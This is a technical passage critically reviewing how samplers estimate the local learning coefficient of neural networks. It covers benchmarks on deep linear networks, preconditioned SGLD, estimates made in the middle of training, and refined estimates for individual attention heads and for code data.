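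The loss w⁴ shows how this can happen. A chain on this loss overshoots once it is more than about 1/√(εnβ) from the minimum. If u is w measured in units of that distance, a step without spring or noise takes u to u − 2u³. Starting from u = 1.1, the next five steps leave the chain at distances of about 1.6, 6.1, 439, 170 million and 10^25 from the minimum. The sixth produces a number too large for standard single-precision arithmetic.

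Noise will eventually push any chain past 1, and how long this takes depends very sharply on the step size ε. With nβ = 72,400, a chain usually escapes within 1,000 steps at ε = 0.001, but fewer than one chain in a thousand escapes within 50,000 steps at ε = 0.0005.

The theorem can be true even though most chains look normal, because it concerns an average over all possible chains. Smaller steps make escapes rarer, but the values in an escaped chain grow so fast that they still dominate the average. A researcher who runs ten chains will probably see no escape, and will throw away any chain that overflows. The remaining chains may therefore be right despite the negative results, but no theorem shows that they are.

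Several groups have designed samplers to avoid the problem, such as "tamed" versions that limit how far the gradient can move the weights in one step. Researchers estimating the LLC have mostly kept the simpler samplers and tested them experimentally.

### A benchmark with exact local values

Hitchcock and Hoogland published the broadest such check in July 2025 and later revised it. They compared five samplers on deep linear networks:

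- SGLD;
- RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which gives each weight its own step size;
- AdamSGLD, which does the same and also averages the gradient over recent steps;
- SGHMC (stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo), which adds momentum, so that the weights tend to keep moving in the same direction;
- SGNHT (a stochastic-gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat), which adds momentum with friction that adjusts itself.

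Lau and colleagues compared estimates at random points with Aoyagi's global coefficient, which is only a lower bound on the local one. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead chose points whose local coefficient they could calculate. The perfect solutions of a linear network form several intersecting surfaces, and the ranks of the products of neighbouring matrices determine which surfaces pass through a given point. The local coefficient λ at that point is half the codimension of the largest of these surfaces, where codimension is the dimension of the weight space minus that of the surface.

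Special points lie where many surfaces cross, and have the lowest λ of any perfect solution. Generic points have randomly chosen ranks and are usually less degenerate. Calculating λ at a generic point requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which becomes infeasible for large networks. The tests at generic points therefore stop at about 10,000 weights, while those at special points use networks with 100,000 to 100 million.

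The codimension rule also limits what the benchmark can test. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. For example, the loss w⁴, with a single real parameter w, has one minimum, so its codimension is 1 and the bound is 1/2, but λ is 1/4. Linear networks always attain the bound, so they include no cases where λ is below it.

Each experiment covered 100 random networks, with one chain per network. The chain length, burn-in, γ, β and dataset size matched Furman and Lau's larger tests. Only the step size varied, so the results give little evidence about how the samplers perform with the large γ and low nβ common in work on language models.

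### Accuracy and failed runs

The main measure was the relative error (λ − λ̂)/λ, which is positive when the estimate is too low. Hitchcock and Hoogland plotted its mean and standard deviation across the networks at each step size, along with the share of runs that failed numerically. They did not include a table of these values.

Every sampler reached an average error near zero at some step size, but for plain SGLD, a significant fraction of runs was already diverging at those step sizes. RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better combined low average error with low spread. Their advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million weights, smaller at 100 million and less certain at 100,000.

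An average error of zero at one step size is weak evidence of good sampling. Small steps make estimates too low because the chain has not settled, and large steps make them too high. As the step size grows, the error must therefore cross zero somewhere, even if the sampler never samples well. Accurate estimates across a wide range of step sizes are better evidence, because errors would not keep cancelling by chance over that range.

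The original algorithm subtracts the loss at w* over the whole dataset, but Hitchcock and Hoogland subtract the loss on the first batch of 500 examples, which adds noise to all their results. Their labels include noise, and the estimate multiplies the noise in that batch by 72,400. This affects all five samplers alike, so it matters more for the size of the spread than for comparing the samplers.

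On the small networks, they tested both kinds of point, using the step size that gave each sampler its best average accuracy.

| Sampler | Generic points | Special points |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | accurate | too low, more spread |
| SGHMC | accurate | similar accuracy, more spread |
| SGNHT | accurate | similar accuracy, more spread |
| RMSProp-SGLD | consistently too high | slightly high at most, more spread |
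| AdamSGLD | consistently too high | slightly high at most, more spread |

SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall in this comparison, although the two adaptive samplers did better at special points in larger networks. Nobody yet knows whether they also do better at generic points, because calculating the true learning coefficients there takes too much computation.

SGLD's low estimates at special points are consistent with the chain being too short. Where two surfaces cross, as in w₁²·w₂², the loss rises only as the fourth power of the distance along the diagonal, so the chain takes longer to reach weights with noticeably higher loss. Larger steps did not help much and caused more failures.

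### How RMSProp preconditioning works

RMSProp is a training method that divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. The sampler borrows this rule. If g is the batch gradient for one weight, each step updates a running average v of its square and sets that weight's own step size:

v ← b·v + (1 − b)·g²

step size = ε/(√v + a)

The decay rate b is often 0.99, so v averages over roughly the last hundred steps. The small constant a prevents division by zero. With a = 0.001, a weight whose gradient is always zero gets a step size of 1,000ε, compared with about ε for a weight whose typical gradient is 1. The sampler multiplies each weight's drift by its new step size and adds noise with variance equal to that step size. If the step sizes were fixed, this rescaling would leave the target distribution unchanged.

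In the simple case where a model fits its data well, the variance of the gradient's batch noise is roughly proportional to the curvature h. So √v grows as √h, and the preconditioned step size falls as 1/√h. If one direction has a thousandth of the curvature of another, plain SGLD explores the shallower one a thousand times more slowly, and preconditioned SGLD about 32 times more slowly. In the earlier example of a bowl with this range of curvatures, the shallow direction would settle in about 200 steps instead of 6,300.

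This works only if the steep and shallow directions line up with individual weights. They do not in the benchmark, because Hitchcock and Hoogland multiply every matrix by random rotations, which spread each direction over many weights. The benchmark uses one ε for 100 networks of different depths and widths, and preconditioning probably does better there because it adjusts ε to the overall size of each network's gradients. Someone studying a single network could make that adjustment by hand, but doing so for every checkpoint of a training run is harder, so automatic adjustment is still useful.

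Preconditioning also introduces an error. When step sizes depend on the current weights, the sampler needs a correction term to sample from the right distribution, and the benchmark's version has none. For a one-dimensional quadratic loss, if v followed the current gradient exactly and a were zero, the chain would visit steep regions too often and the estimate would be 1 instead of 1/2. Averaging over past steps and over many weights makes the real effect much smaller. The error may still contribute to the high estimates at generic points, for which Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation.

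### A visible failure

When the step size is too large, RMSProp-SGLD fails abruptly. Its loss trace shows large spikes, and its estimates rise to many times the upper limit for the true λ, which is half the number of weights, so anyone can recognise the failure without knowing the true value. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, and its traces show little sign of a problem. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore count RMSProp-SGLD's abrupt failure as an advantage. Users get no such warning when the steps are too small to explore the shallow directions.

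They also tried plain and preconditioned SGLD on a four-layer attention-only transformer trained on the Pile, a large text dataset. They varied only the weights of one attention head and estimated its LLC at checkpoints throughout training, with step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. RMSProp-SGLD gave similar curves over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD did, and its traces had fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD returned no number, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong one.

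The head's true coefficient is unknown, so this experiment measures the consistency of the estimates, not their accuracy. The estimates would also agree across step sizes if the spring were too strong.

### When errors keep the ranking

Many applications only need to rank LLCs, for example to tell whether the LLC rose between two checkpoints. Hitchcock and Hoogland measured how well samplers do this with the order preservation rate, the share of all pairs of networks whose estimates are in the same order as their true coefficients, which would be 50% for random guesses. On the larger networks, RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD again did better over a wider range of step sizes, and they ordered networks well even at step sizes too small to give accurate values.

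That last result makes sense if a short chain recovers a similar fraction of λ in every network. If every estimate is 40% of the true value, the estimates are still in the right order. Random errors also rarely change the order of two coefficients when their true values are far apart. With independent errors of 5% in each estimate, two coefficients that differ by 10% come out in the right order about 92% of the time, compared with 61% for two that differ by 2%.

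Most of the benchmark's pairs were easy to order. In the 10-million class, widths ranged from 500 to 2,000, and λ grows roughly as the square of the width. If width were all that mattered, only about one pair in twelve would differ in λ by less than 10%. A sampler that guessed the order of those pairs and got the rest right would still score about 96%. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a sampler can order two checkpoints of one network whose coefficients differ by a few per cent.

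The rates also come only from special points, so they leave out the difference in bias between special and generic points. For two solutions of the same task in the same network, this difference usually wouldn't change the ranking, because the special point has the lower λ and SGLD underestimates it, which exaggerates the gap. But training changes the function the network computes, and its complexity and degeneracy can rise together. Suppose λ rises from 100 at a generic point to 110 at a special one, and SGLD underestimates only the second, by 15%. The estimates would then fall from 100 to 93.5 even though λ rose.

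Quartic directions can also reverse a ranking, as shallow quadratic ones did in the earlier example. A network whose loss has 40 quadratic directions of curvature 25 and 400 directions of the form w⁴ has a true coefficient of 120, while one with 160 quadratic directions of curvature 25 has a true coefficient of 80. With the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for their language model, each quadratic direction contributes its full 1/2, but each quartic one contributes only 0.006 instead of 0.25, so the estimates would be about 22 and 80. Linear networks have no such quartic directions, so the benchmark could not have detected this.

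### Adoption since 2025

RMSProp-SGLD quickly became a common choice for such work. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (October 2025) reports that it also beat plain SGLD on a small two-layer linear network with a known coefficient. Varying the decay rate b and the constant a within a certain range made little difference, so the later sweep kept them fixed.

The settings for the main results, however, were chosen to match a direct test of one example's influence on another, rather than the known coefficient. In that test, the researchers removed an example and retrained the network. The chosen settings had γ = 5,000, and strong springs with small steps generally matched the test best. Settings that work well for measuring influence may not work well for estimating λ, so a sampler calibrated on one quantity still needs to be checked on the other.

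In 2026, Hitchcock and colleagues used the same sampler on two transformers, with about 15 million and 430,000 weights. They cite the benchmark as evidence that the approach recovers local geometry, but their nβ for both networks was far below the benchmark's 72,400. Retraining the larger network supports their results more directly, because they had correctly predicted from the sampler's measurements which data would speed up learning.

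### What region a chain explores

Convergence might be easier to prove if the weights were confined to a bounded region, which Watanabe's theorem also assumes. The Gaussian spring does not confine them this way, so neither theory covers the benchmark's good results. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard this as an open problem, and think the central question is what determines a chain's "effective support", the region it explores in practice.

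How far the samples get from w* depends on the length of the chain as well as on the spring. In Furman and Lau's largest tests, the chains were so short that a weight with no force on it would drift only about 0.03, far less than the spring allowed. In a network with 100 million weights, such drifts add up to a distance of about 316 from w*, compared with about 10,000 if the spring were the only limit. Nearly all the samples late in such a chain would lie in a thin shell, at about the same distance from w*. They do not fill the small ball in the definition of λ, and no formula gives the radius of the ball they correspond to.

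The choice of region can change the answer even when the sampler makes no error. In the earlier example w₁²·w₂⁴, a chain that drifts this little from the point (0, 0.5) gives about 1/2. If it ran about 250 times longer, it could reach the line w₂ = 0, and the estimate would fall towards 1/4. Although the longer chain would be closer to converging on its stated target, the shorter one gives the coefficient of the point where it started.

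## Estimates taken in the middle of training

Singular learning theory defines the local learning coefficient (LLC) at a local minimum of the population loss. Researchers who study how networks develop want to track the LLC over training, so they apply the estimator to every checkpoint, including those where the network is still improving. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that such checkpoints typically violate the conditions under which the LLC is defined. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) adds that there is no clear way to check whether given weights are at a minimum. The estimator still returns a number when they are not, but there is no true LLC to compare it with.

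### What the estimator returns on a slope

Suppose the loss near the checkpoint is a plain slope with gradient g and no curvature, so that moving the weights by x changes the loss by g·x. The sampler's target is then proportional to exp(−nβ·g·x − (γ/2)‖x‖²). This is a Gaussian with variance 1/γ in every direction, but its centre has drifted from the checkpoint to −nβg/γ, where the downhill push balances the spring. The average loss is lower there by nβ‖g‖²/γ. Multiplying by nβ gives

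λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ

Cai derives the same result. The estimate is negative however gentle the slope, although λ itself is always positive.

Curvature adds a positive contribution. For a direction with slope g and positive curvature h, a settled chain with small steps gives

½·nβh/(nβh + γ) − (nβg)²·(nβh + 2γ)/(2(nβh + γ)²)

The first term is the earlier bowl formula. With a weak spring, the second term becomes nβ·g²/(2h), where g²/(2h) is the checkpoint's height above the bottom of the bowl. The estimate is then λ minus nβ times the amount by which the loss could still fall nearby. A stronger spring makes the second term smaller, so a slope in a bowl can lower the estimate by at most nβ·g²/(2h).

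The error therefore depends heavily on nβ. The table applies these formulas to the five experiments whose settings were given earlier. The last column gives the gradient norm at which a plain slope would lower the estimate by 10, taking the length of the chain into account.

| Experiment | nβ | Most that 0.01 of remaining loss can subtract | Gradient length that subtracts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks | 72,400 | 724 | 0.002 |
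| ResNet18 | 4,600 | 46 | 0.04 |
| Language model | 21.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Regression transformer, γ = 67 | 67 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Regression transformer, γ = 0.01 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Slopes in the loss distort the estimates most at the settings closest to the theory. The low nβ used for the language model makes the estimates miss much of the degeneracy, but it also makes them less sensitive to slopes.

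Cai's small MNIST networks, sampled at nβ = 10,000, had no such protection. After one epoch, the estimate averaged −3,161 over five networks. The sampled losses were on average 0.32 below the checkpoint's loss of 0.79, so the chain had in effect continued training the network. The average estimate turned positive between epochs 8 and 9, and reached 253 at epoch 40 and 373 at epoch 100.

Cai also recomputed the curve from the same chains, replacing the loss at the checkpoint with two other reference losses. With the lowest loss on each checkpoint's own chain, the estimate fell from 235 at epoch 1 to 117 at epoch 40 and 91 at epoch 100. With the lowest loss on the final checkpoint's chain, it fell from 4,322 to 503 and then 91. The usual estimate rises over the same epochs.

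### Holding the chain closer

Hoogland and colleagues rely mainly on a strong spring, and report that their estimates are stable throughout training with enough localisation. This can work when the slope runs along a shallow direction, as the formula shows. With 100 directions of curvature 50, one flat direction with a slope of 1, and nβ = 21.7, the slope subtracts 471 at γ = 1 and the estimate is about −421. At γ = 100, the slope subtracts 4.7 and the estimate is about 41, compared with 50 for the steep directions alone.

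However, the same spring also suppresses every other shallow direction, including those that make the minimum degenerate. Raising γ also stops helping once the spring outweighs the curvature in every direction. The estimate is then (nβ/γ)·(½·trace of the Hessian − nβ‖g‖²), and raising γ further shrinks both terms by the same factor, so it cannot turn a negative estimate positive.

Hoogland and colleagues find it surprising that estimation works far from a minimum, and leave the explanation as an open problem. They suggest the sampler may be measuring the LLC of a different loss, whose gradient is zero at the current weights. A theorem in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* could make this idea precise. It compares a chain run on the true data distribution with one run on a truncated version of it, using the same noise. If the two losses have nearly the same gradients around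 the chain, the chains probably stay close. A network that has learned only some of the patterns in its data might be near a minimum of the truncated loss, and the estimate would describe that minimum.

However, the theorem requires γ to exceed nβM, where M is an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change, and so is at least as large as the steepest curvature. When γ is that large, every direction contributes less than half of what it should, so the estimate is close to a measure of curvature. At the language model's settings, this condition on γ fails if any curvature is above 4.6.

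### Tests at trained weights and known critical points

Hoogland and colleagues also point out that the estimator recovered known values in deep linear networks at weights found by training, which need not be exact minima. But at nβ = 72,400, a remaining loss of only 0.00014 could have lowered an estimate by 10, so the accurate results suggest that the weights were very close to a minimum. The results are therefore little evidence of how accurate the estimator is at a checkpoint in the middle of training, where the loss can still fall substantially.

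Chen and colleagues offer more relevant evidence from the toy model of superposition, whose training passes near known critical points. Their estimates at these points were in the order that theory predicts. The estimates were 7.7 and 9.9 for the two pentagons, whose true coefficients are 7 and 8.5, and 9.0 for the hexagon, whose true coefficient is also 8.5.

To get these values, Chen and colleagues ran ten chains at each point and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. They set the step size by hand so that most chains passed. The points with the highest losses needed steps 100 times smaller than the hexagon did. For the curve over training, they used a single step size because they could not know in advance which critical point a run would visit. Some of those estimates were negative because the chain had dropped to a solution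 with lower loss.

### Removing the downhill direction

Another remedy is to remove from each sampling step its component along g, the gradient at the checkpoint. Researchers have tried this on small networks trained on modular addition. Every displacement x from the checkpoint then satisfies g·x = 0, so the checkpoint is always a critical point of the loss restricted to those displacements.

Restricting the chain to directions orthogonal to the gradient requires the gradient over the full dataset, because the loss would still slope in some of the remaining directions if the gradient came from one batch. Removing one direction lowers the estimate by at most about 1/2. A more serious problem is that the critical point of the restricted loss may be a saddle, from which the chain can still move downhill. The result also depends on the coordinates, because rescaling the weights changes which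 directions are orthogonal to the gradient.

Even without a saddle, the restricted loss can be much less degenerate than the minimum the network is approaching. For example, if a network has 100 weights and its loss is the sum of their fourth powers, λ is 25 at the minimum. At a checkpoint where every weight is 0.3, the restricted loss is quadratic in 99 directions, and perfect sampling at nβ = 72,400 would give an estimate of about 49.5. The estimate would halve as training moved the weights to zero, even though the network was approaching the same minimum.

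### Using the same settings throughout

Comparing checkpoints fairly seems to require using the same sampler settings for all of them, but the loss landscape changes during training, so settings that suit one checkpoint may not suit another. Lau and colleagues used the same settings for every checkpoint and training run in some ResNet18 experiments, and Carroll and colleagues chose theirs using a small subset of runs and checkpoints. A preconditioned sampler adapts its steps to each checkpoint but leaves γ and nβ fixed.

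*Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026), which compares the LLC with measures that need less compute, fixes one step size and one γ for each training setup. In one setup, γ was 100 in an older series of runs and 1,000 after retuning. Sampling nine times as much changed the ratio between estimates before and after a transition by no more than the variation between seeds. This is a useful check on chain length, but no amount of sampling reveals directions that the γ term suppresses.

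Fixed settings also produce failed runs, and dropping negative estimates can noticeably shift an average over only five seeds, the number in Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 experiments. If the estimates were −20, 10, 30, 60 and 90, dropping the negative one would raise the mean from 34 to 47.5. Negative estimates are most likely where the slope is steep, so this bias can change over training and alter the shape of the curve. A rule set in advance, like that of Chen and colleagues, makes the selection visible but does not remove the bias.

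Reusing the random seed at every checkpoint cancels much of the random error in the difference between neighbouring checkpoints, if they respond similarly to the same noise. Hoogland and colleagues report a standard deviation between seeds of 4.2, averaged over the training of their regression transformer. The difference between two independent estimates would then have a standard deviation of 5.9. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, it would be 1.9. A small bump in the curve could still come from the particular noise sequence. In their comparison, seeding made a noticeable difference only towards the end of training, so bumps there most need checking with another seed.

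### A loss that is not a standard likelihood

Transformers make a prediction at every position in a text, and the predictions share most of their context, so Hoogland and colleagues do not treat the average loss over positions as a likelihood of independent samples. For the comparison mentioned earlier, they built a proper likelihood by giving each regression example a random context length and scoring only the prediction at the end. The population loss and λ are the same under both methods. The losses differ only on a finite dataset, and they gave nearly the same estimates except at the final checkpoint, where the average loss gave a higher one.

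For a language model, the ordinary loss is closer to a likelihood than this suggests. By the chain rule of probability, the next-token losses over a text sum to minus the log of the probability that the model assigns to the whole text after its first token. If the texts are independent, this sum is a proper negative log-likelihood. Averaging per token divides it by a constant, which leaves λ unchanged but affects the temperature. With 1,023 predictions per text, nβ = 21.7 on the average loss corresponds to only about 0.02 on the summed loss. Distance from the theory's low-temperature limit is therefore a bigger concern than the shared context.

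### What a rise or fall can mean

The curve may rise because the network has moved towards a minimum with a higher λ, because some directions have become steeper relative to γ/nβ, or because the network has come closer to a minimum and the negative slope term has shrunk.

The slope's effect is the easiest to check. A rough upper limit on it is nβ times the amount by which the network's loss later falls. If the language model's loss later falls by 0.5, the slope should account for a rise in the estimate of no more than about 11. A more direct check is to change nβ and γ by the same factor. In a quadratic landscape, this changes the slope's contribution by that factor and leaves the curvature's contribution unchanged. For example, if the estimate is −10 with both settings at 60, and 20 with both at 30, the slope lowered it by 60 in the first case and 30 in the second. Without the slope, the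 estimate would be 50 in both cases. Researchers can also train a copy of the checkpoint at a low learning rate until its loss levels off and repeat the estimate there, provided that the copy's predictions have hardly changed.

Changes in curvature are harder to separate from changes in λ. If 300 directions flatten from curvature 20 to curvature 2, their contribution to λ stays at 150. At the language model's settings, the estimate would fall from about 141 to 47. With a weaker spring (γ = 1) and sufficiently small steps, it would fall only from 150 to 147. Weakening the spring and lengthening the chain therefore tests whether a change in the estimate comes from curvature. But a weak spring also lets the chain move down any slope in the loss, so the test works best where the gradient is small, such as on a plateau.

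Comparing the curve with the Hessian's trace is a weaker check. The regression transformer's estimate rose while its trace fell, but that does not establish that λ rose. If 50 directions flattened from curvature 20 to 10 while 100 others steepened from 0.1 to 1, the trace would fall from 1,010 to 600 while λ stayed at 75. At that experiment's settings, the estimate would still rise from about 31 to 49, because steep directions already contribute almost fully to it and shallow ones do not.

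In Cai's experiments, the usual estimate rose between epochs 40 and 100 in all five networks at each of four spring strengths, with an average rise of between 48 and 417. Cai's variance-based estimate, corrected for batch noise, also rose in 19 of the 20 cases. But a slope in the loss at the checkpoint also raises the variance of the loss. When Cai subtracted the part of the loss that follows the checkpoint's gradient, the variance-based estimate fell on average at all four strengths. The late rise is therefore reproducible, but it cannot be attributed to λ or to curvature alone.

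*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* provides a clearer case, because the network's behaviour on each plateau is known. Its agent learns to reach a goal in a grid. On the first plateau, the agent moves up or left at random. On the second, it heads for the top-left corner, collecting the goal if it is on the way. On the third, it goes straight to the goal. Over 25 runs, the mean estimates on these plateaus were 28, 126 and 329.

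During the last plateau, the estimate slowly fell while the agent's behaviour and its shortfall from the best possible reward barely changed. The paper attributes this to training finding simpler representations of the same behaviour. A shrinking slope would have raised the estimate, so it cannot explain the fall, but flattening curvature could. Estimates with several values of γ at those checkpoints would help to distinguish flattening curvature from a fall in λ.

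## Estimates for one part of a network or one kind of data

An LLC estimate for a whole network is a single number, so a change in it doesn't show which part of the network has changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues; released October 2024, published at ICLR 2025) introduced two narrower versions of the LLC.

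The weight-refined LLC is computed for one component of the network, such as an attention head. The trained weights w* consist of v*, the weights of that component, and u*, all the others. With u* held fixed, the loss depends only on the component's weights v, and the weight-refined LLC is the LLC of this restricted loss at v*. The data-refined LLC lets every weight vary but measures the loss on a different data distribution, such as computer code. Combining the two gives an LLC for one head on one kind of data.

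The estimator keeps the same formula for λ̂ and needs only small changes. For weight refinement, the sampler projects each step onto the chosen weights, so the gradient, the noise and the spring move only those weights. For data refinement, the sampler draws its batches from the chosen data and uses them to compute both the gradients and the recorded losses.

### Why the parts do not add up to the whole

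The coefficients of a network's components are not shares of the coefficient of the whole network. Two weights are enough to show this.

| Loss and trained point | w₁ alone | w₂ alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² at (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (w₁·w₂)² at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (w₁·w₂)² at (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (w₁ + w₂)² at (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (w₁² + w₂)² at (0, 0) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

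In the second row, freezing either weight at zero makes the loss zero for every value of the other. Each part therefore has a coefficient of zero, and a sampler that moved one weight at a time would record no rise in loss. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a small model with this loss. Its output is a + b − ab, the correct output is 1, and training has reached a = b = 1. Setting either a or b to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. Each part can fully replace the other, so estimates for the separate parts detect neither.

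The fourth row shows the opposite error. Only the sum of the two weights matters, so an increase in one can cancel a decrease in the other. Freezing one weight prevents this, and the separate coefficients add up to twice the true total. In the last row, the two weights together form a regular model after a change of coordinates, but w₁ alone has a quartic loss. A component can therefore look degenerate because of the values at which the other components are frozen.

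For a quadratic loss, Ji and colleagues prove that the estimate for a group of components is at most the sum of the estimates for its members. For the eight first-layer heads of Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, they found a joint estimate 5.8% below the sum. Removing all eight heads does far more damage than the eight separate removals added together, which means the heads back each other up strongly, but the near-additive estimates do not show this.

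Freezing the other weights preserves the symmetries inside a head. Multiplying a head's query matrix by an invertible matrix and adjusting its key matrix to compensate leaves the attention pattern unchanged, and the value and output matrices have a similar symmetry. If the heads in the model that Wang and colleagues studied have the usual width of 32, each has 32,768 weights in these four matrices. The two symmetries give 2,048 flat directions when the matrices have full rank, so a head's true coefficient is at most 15,360. Freezing does exclude trade-offs between heads, such as one head writing more of something while another writes less.

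### Sixteen attention heads

Wang and colleagues applied the method to the language model with 3 million weights that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. The model has two layers of eight attention heads each, without the feed-forward layers that most transformers have. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so the head labelled 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer.

To find out what each head does without using the LLC, they replaced its output with its average value (mean ablation). They took the 1,000 token positions where this raised the loss most, out of 100,000 samples of training data. A program checked those positions for known patterns, and the researchers inspected the rest by hand. They found two previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, one current-token head and two induction heads. They called the other eleven multigram heads because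 they had mostly memorised common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps. Three of the eleven specialise in paired symbols or expressions, such as brackets or "neither … nor". Head 1:5 is the clearest example, with 98% of its most affected positions fitting that pattern.

The heads' LLC curves start out similar and diverge during training. Wang and colleagues grouped them with K-means, which assigns each curve to the group whose average it is closest to. In layer 1, using two groups separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads, and three other clustering methods gave the same result. Two heads chosen at random from the eight would be the induction heads one time in 28. With four groups, the multigram heads were split into three pairs. One pair was the two heads that specialise in brackets and similar constructions, but the division between the other two pairs had no obvious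 functional explanation.

The agreement is weaker in layer 0. With two groups, multigram head 0:0 clustered with the previous-token and current-token heads instead of the other multigram heads. With three groups, either 0:0 or the current-token head formed its own group, depending on the method. Early in training, 0:0 attended mainly to spaces, which may explain its unusual curve. Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by eye because standard measures of clustering quality were little help with only eight curves per layer. That choice could account for some of the agreement.

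They also report that multigram heads with higher final estimates had memorised more multigrams, but they plot this relationship without giving a correlation coefficient. They describe the trend in layer 1, which has only six multigram heads, and with six points a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Their count of memorised multigrams is the number of different patterns among the 1,000 positions where ablating the head worsens predictions most, so it measures the variety of the head's most important predictions, not everything it has memorised. A head that closes brackets gets a low count almost automatically, because there are few kinds of bracket.

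Three more training runs with different random seeds gave similar curves. Two of the four runs, counting the first, developed two induction heads and two previous-token heads, and the other two developed one of each. Groups fitted to the first run correctly classified most heads in the new runs, but they mislabelled a previous-token head as a current-token head in one run and failed to distinguish the current-token head in another. This is better evidence than the original clustering because the researchers could not adjust the groups to suit the new runs. It shows that heads of the same type have similar estimates throughout training, but it doesn't establish what the estimates measure.

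### Could simpler measures find the same thing?

Wang and colleagues sampled with nβ = 30, γ = 200 and a step size of 0.001, using four chains of 200 steps and no burn-in. The large γ makes the chains settle quickly, so including the early steps lowers the estimate by less than 3%. But with these settings, a direction with a curvature of 6.7 contributes only half of what it should. If every direction has a much lower curvature than that, a head's estimate is about 0.075 times the trace of its Hessian.

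When Wang and colleagues compared the estimates with the trace, the traces of individual heads also separated some of the types, but less clearly. In layer 1, induction head 1:7 stood out because its trace peaked later, while 1:6 looked like a multigram head. On code, the traces were too noisy to interpret. At the end of training, however, the trace ranked the heads in a similar order to the LLC estimates. Resampling ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different input, gave a ranking very close to that of the LLC estimates. The final ranking therefore gives little reason to prefer the LLC to measures that take less compute, and the case for it depends on the shapes of the curves over training.

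Ablation scores also identified most of the head types during training. They picked out the unusual early behaviour of head 0:0 better than the LLC did, but distinguished head 1:6 and the current-token head less well.

Wang and colleagues tried to compare the estimates with the rank of the Hessian, but the results were inconclusive. They had to choose a threshold below which an eigenvalue counts as zero, and one of the two they used was 500. At that threshold, a direction with a curvature of 100 would not count towards the rank, although it adds 1/2 to λ.

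Wang and colleagues' choice of threshold raises another problem. They report that the largest eigenvalue reached about 5,000 during training, but if the loss were quadratic, chains with their settings would diverge along any direction with a curvature above about 127. The steepest directions may lie outside the individual heads, or the two calculations may have scaled the loss differently. But the discrepancy matters for the estimates they made by sampling the whole network with various datasets.

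The estimates may also differ from the trace because the sampler moves to where the loss is no longer quadratic, rather than because the trained weights are degenerate. With γ = 200, a weight that the loss doesn't constrain moves about 0.07 from its trained value. That is about the typical initial size of weights with 256 inputs, like these.

### Two induction heads and computer code

Wang and colleagues used data refinement to test two predictions they had made in advance. They expected the induction heads to have higher estimates on code from GitHub than on the training data, because code contains many repeated names and phrases. They expected the multigram heads to have lower estimates on code, because many of the word sequences those heads had memorised are rare there. Both predictions were correct.

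The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had nearly the same final estimate on the training data, but on code the estimate for 1:6 was clearly higher. This suggested that 1:6 had specialised in patterns common in code. Ablation supported this, as the positions that depended most on 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters than those that depended on 1:7.

The code estimates also suggested that head 1:6 developed several thousand steps later than head 1:7. To check this, Wang and colleagues measured how much better the network predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how well it uses context. They repeated the measurement with each head ablated in turn, so that any improvement had to come from the other head. The improvement with 1:7 ablated coincided with the peak in the code estimate for 1:6, and the improvement with 1:6 ablated coincided with the peak for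 1:7. This is the study's best evidence for data refinement, because the peaks in the estimates matched changes in behaviour that were measured without the sampler.

However, a head that matters more on code does not necessarily have a higher true coefficient there. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 along some weight on ordinary text and 5 on code, because the relevant pattern is more common in code. The weight contributes 1/2 to λ in both cases, but with the study's settings it would contribute 0.065 to the estimate on text and 0.21 on code. With γ = 1 and the same nβ, it would contribute 0.48 and 0.50.

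Ji and colleagues prove a general version of this for a loss defined as the divergence between the perturbed network's predictions and those of the original checkpoint. Two data distributions then give the same λ if the ratio of their probabilities stays between two positive bounds. Making some contexts more common and others rarer therefore changes the estimate but not the coefficient. Code could still have a different coefficient if it contained contexts that never occur in the other data, since these could constrain new directions in parameter space.

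### Data on which the network is not at a minimum

If w* is a minimum of the loss over all the weights, then v* is a minimum over the weights of any component when the other weights are frozen. But training reduces the loss on all the training data together, so the loss on one kind of data can still have a downhill slope at w*. Every neighbourhood of w* then contains weights with lower loss on that data, so the definition of the data-refined LLC fails.

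For example, suppose that the loss from a single weight w is w² on text and (w − 1)² on code, and that the training data are 90% text. Training settles at w = 0.1. Each loss has a coefficient of 1/2 at its own minimum. But on code, a sampler started at w = 0.1 would move towards w = 1, where the loss is lower, and with the settings above the estimate would be about −9.8.

A slope in a bowl-shaped loss can only lower an estimate, so it cannot explain why the induction heads had higher estimates on code. It could explain some of the fall in the multigram heads' estimates. It could also have widened the gap between heads 1:6 and 1:7, if the loss on code sloped more steeply in the weights of 1:7. Computing the gradient of the loss on code for each head's weights would settle both questions and takes little compute.

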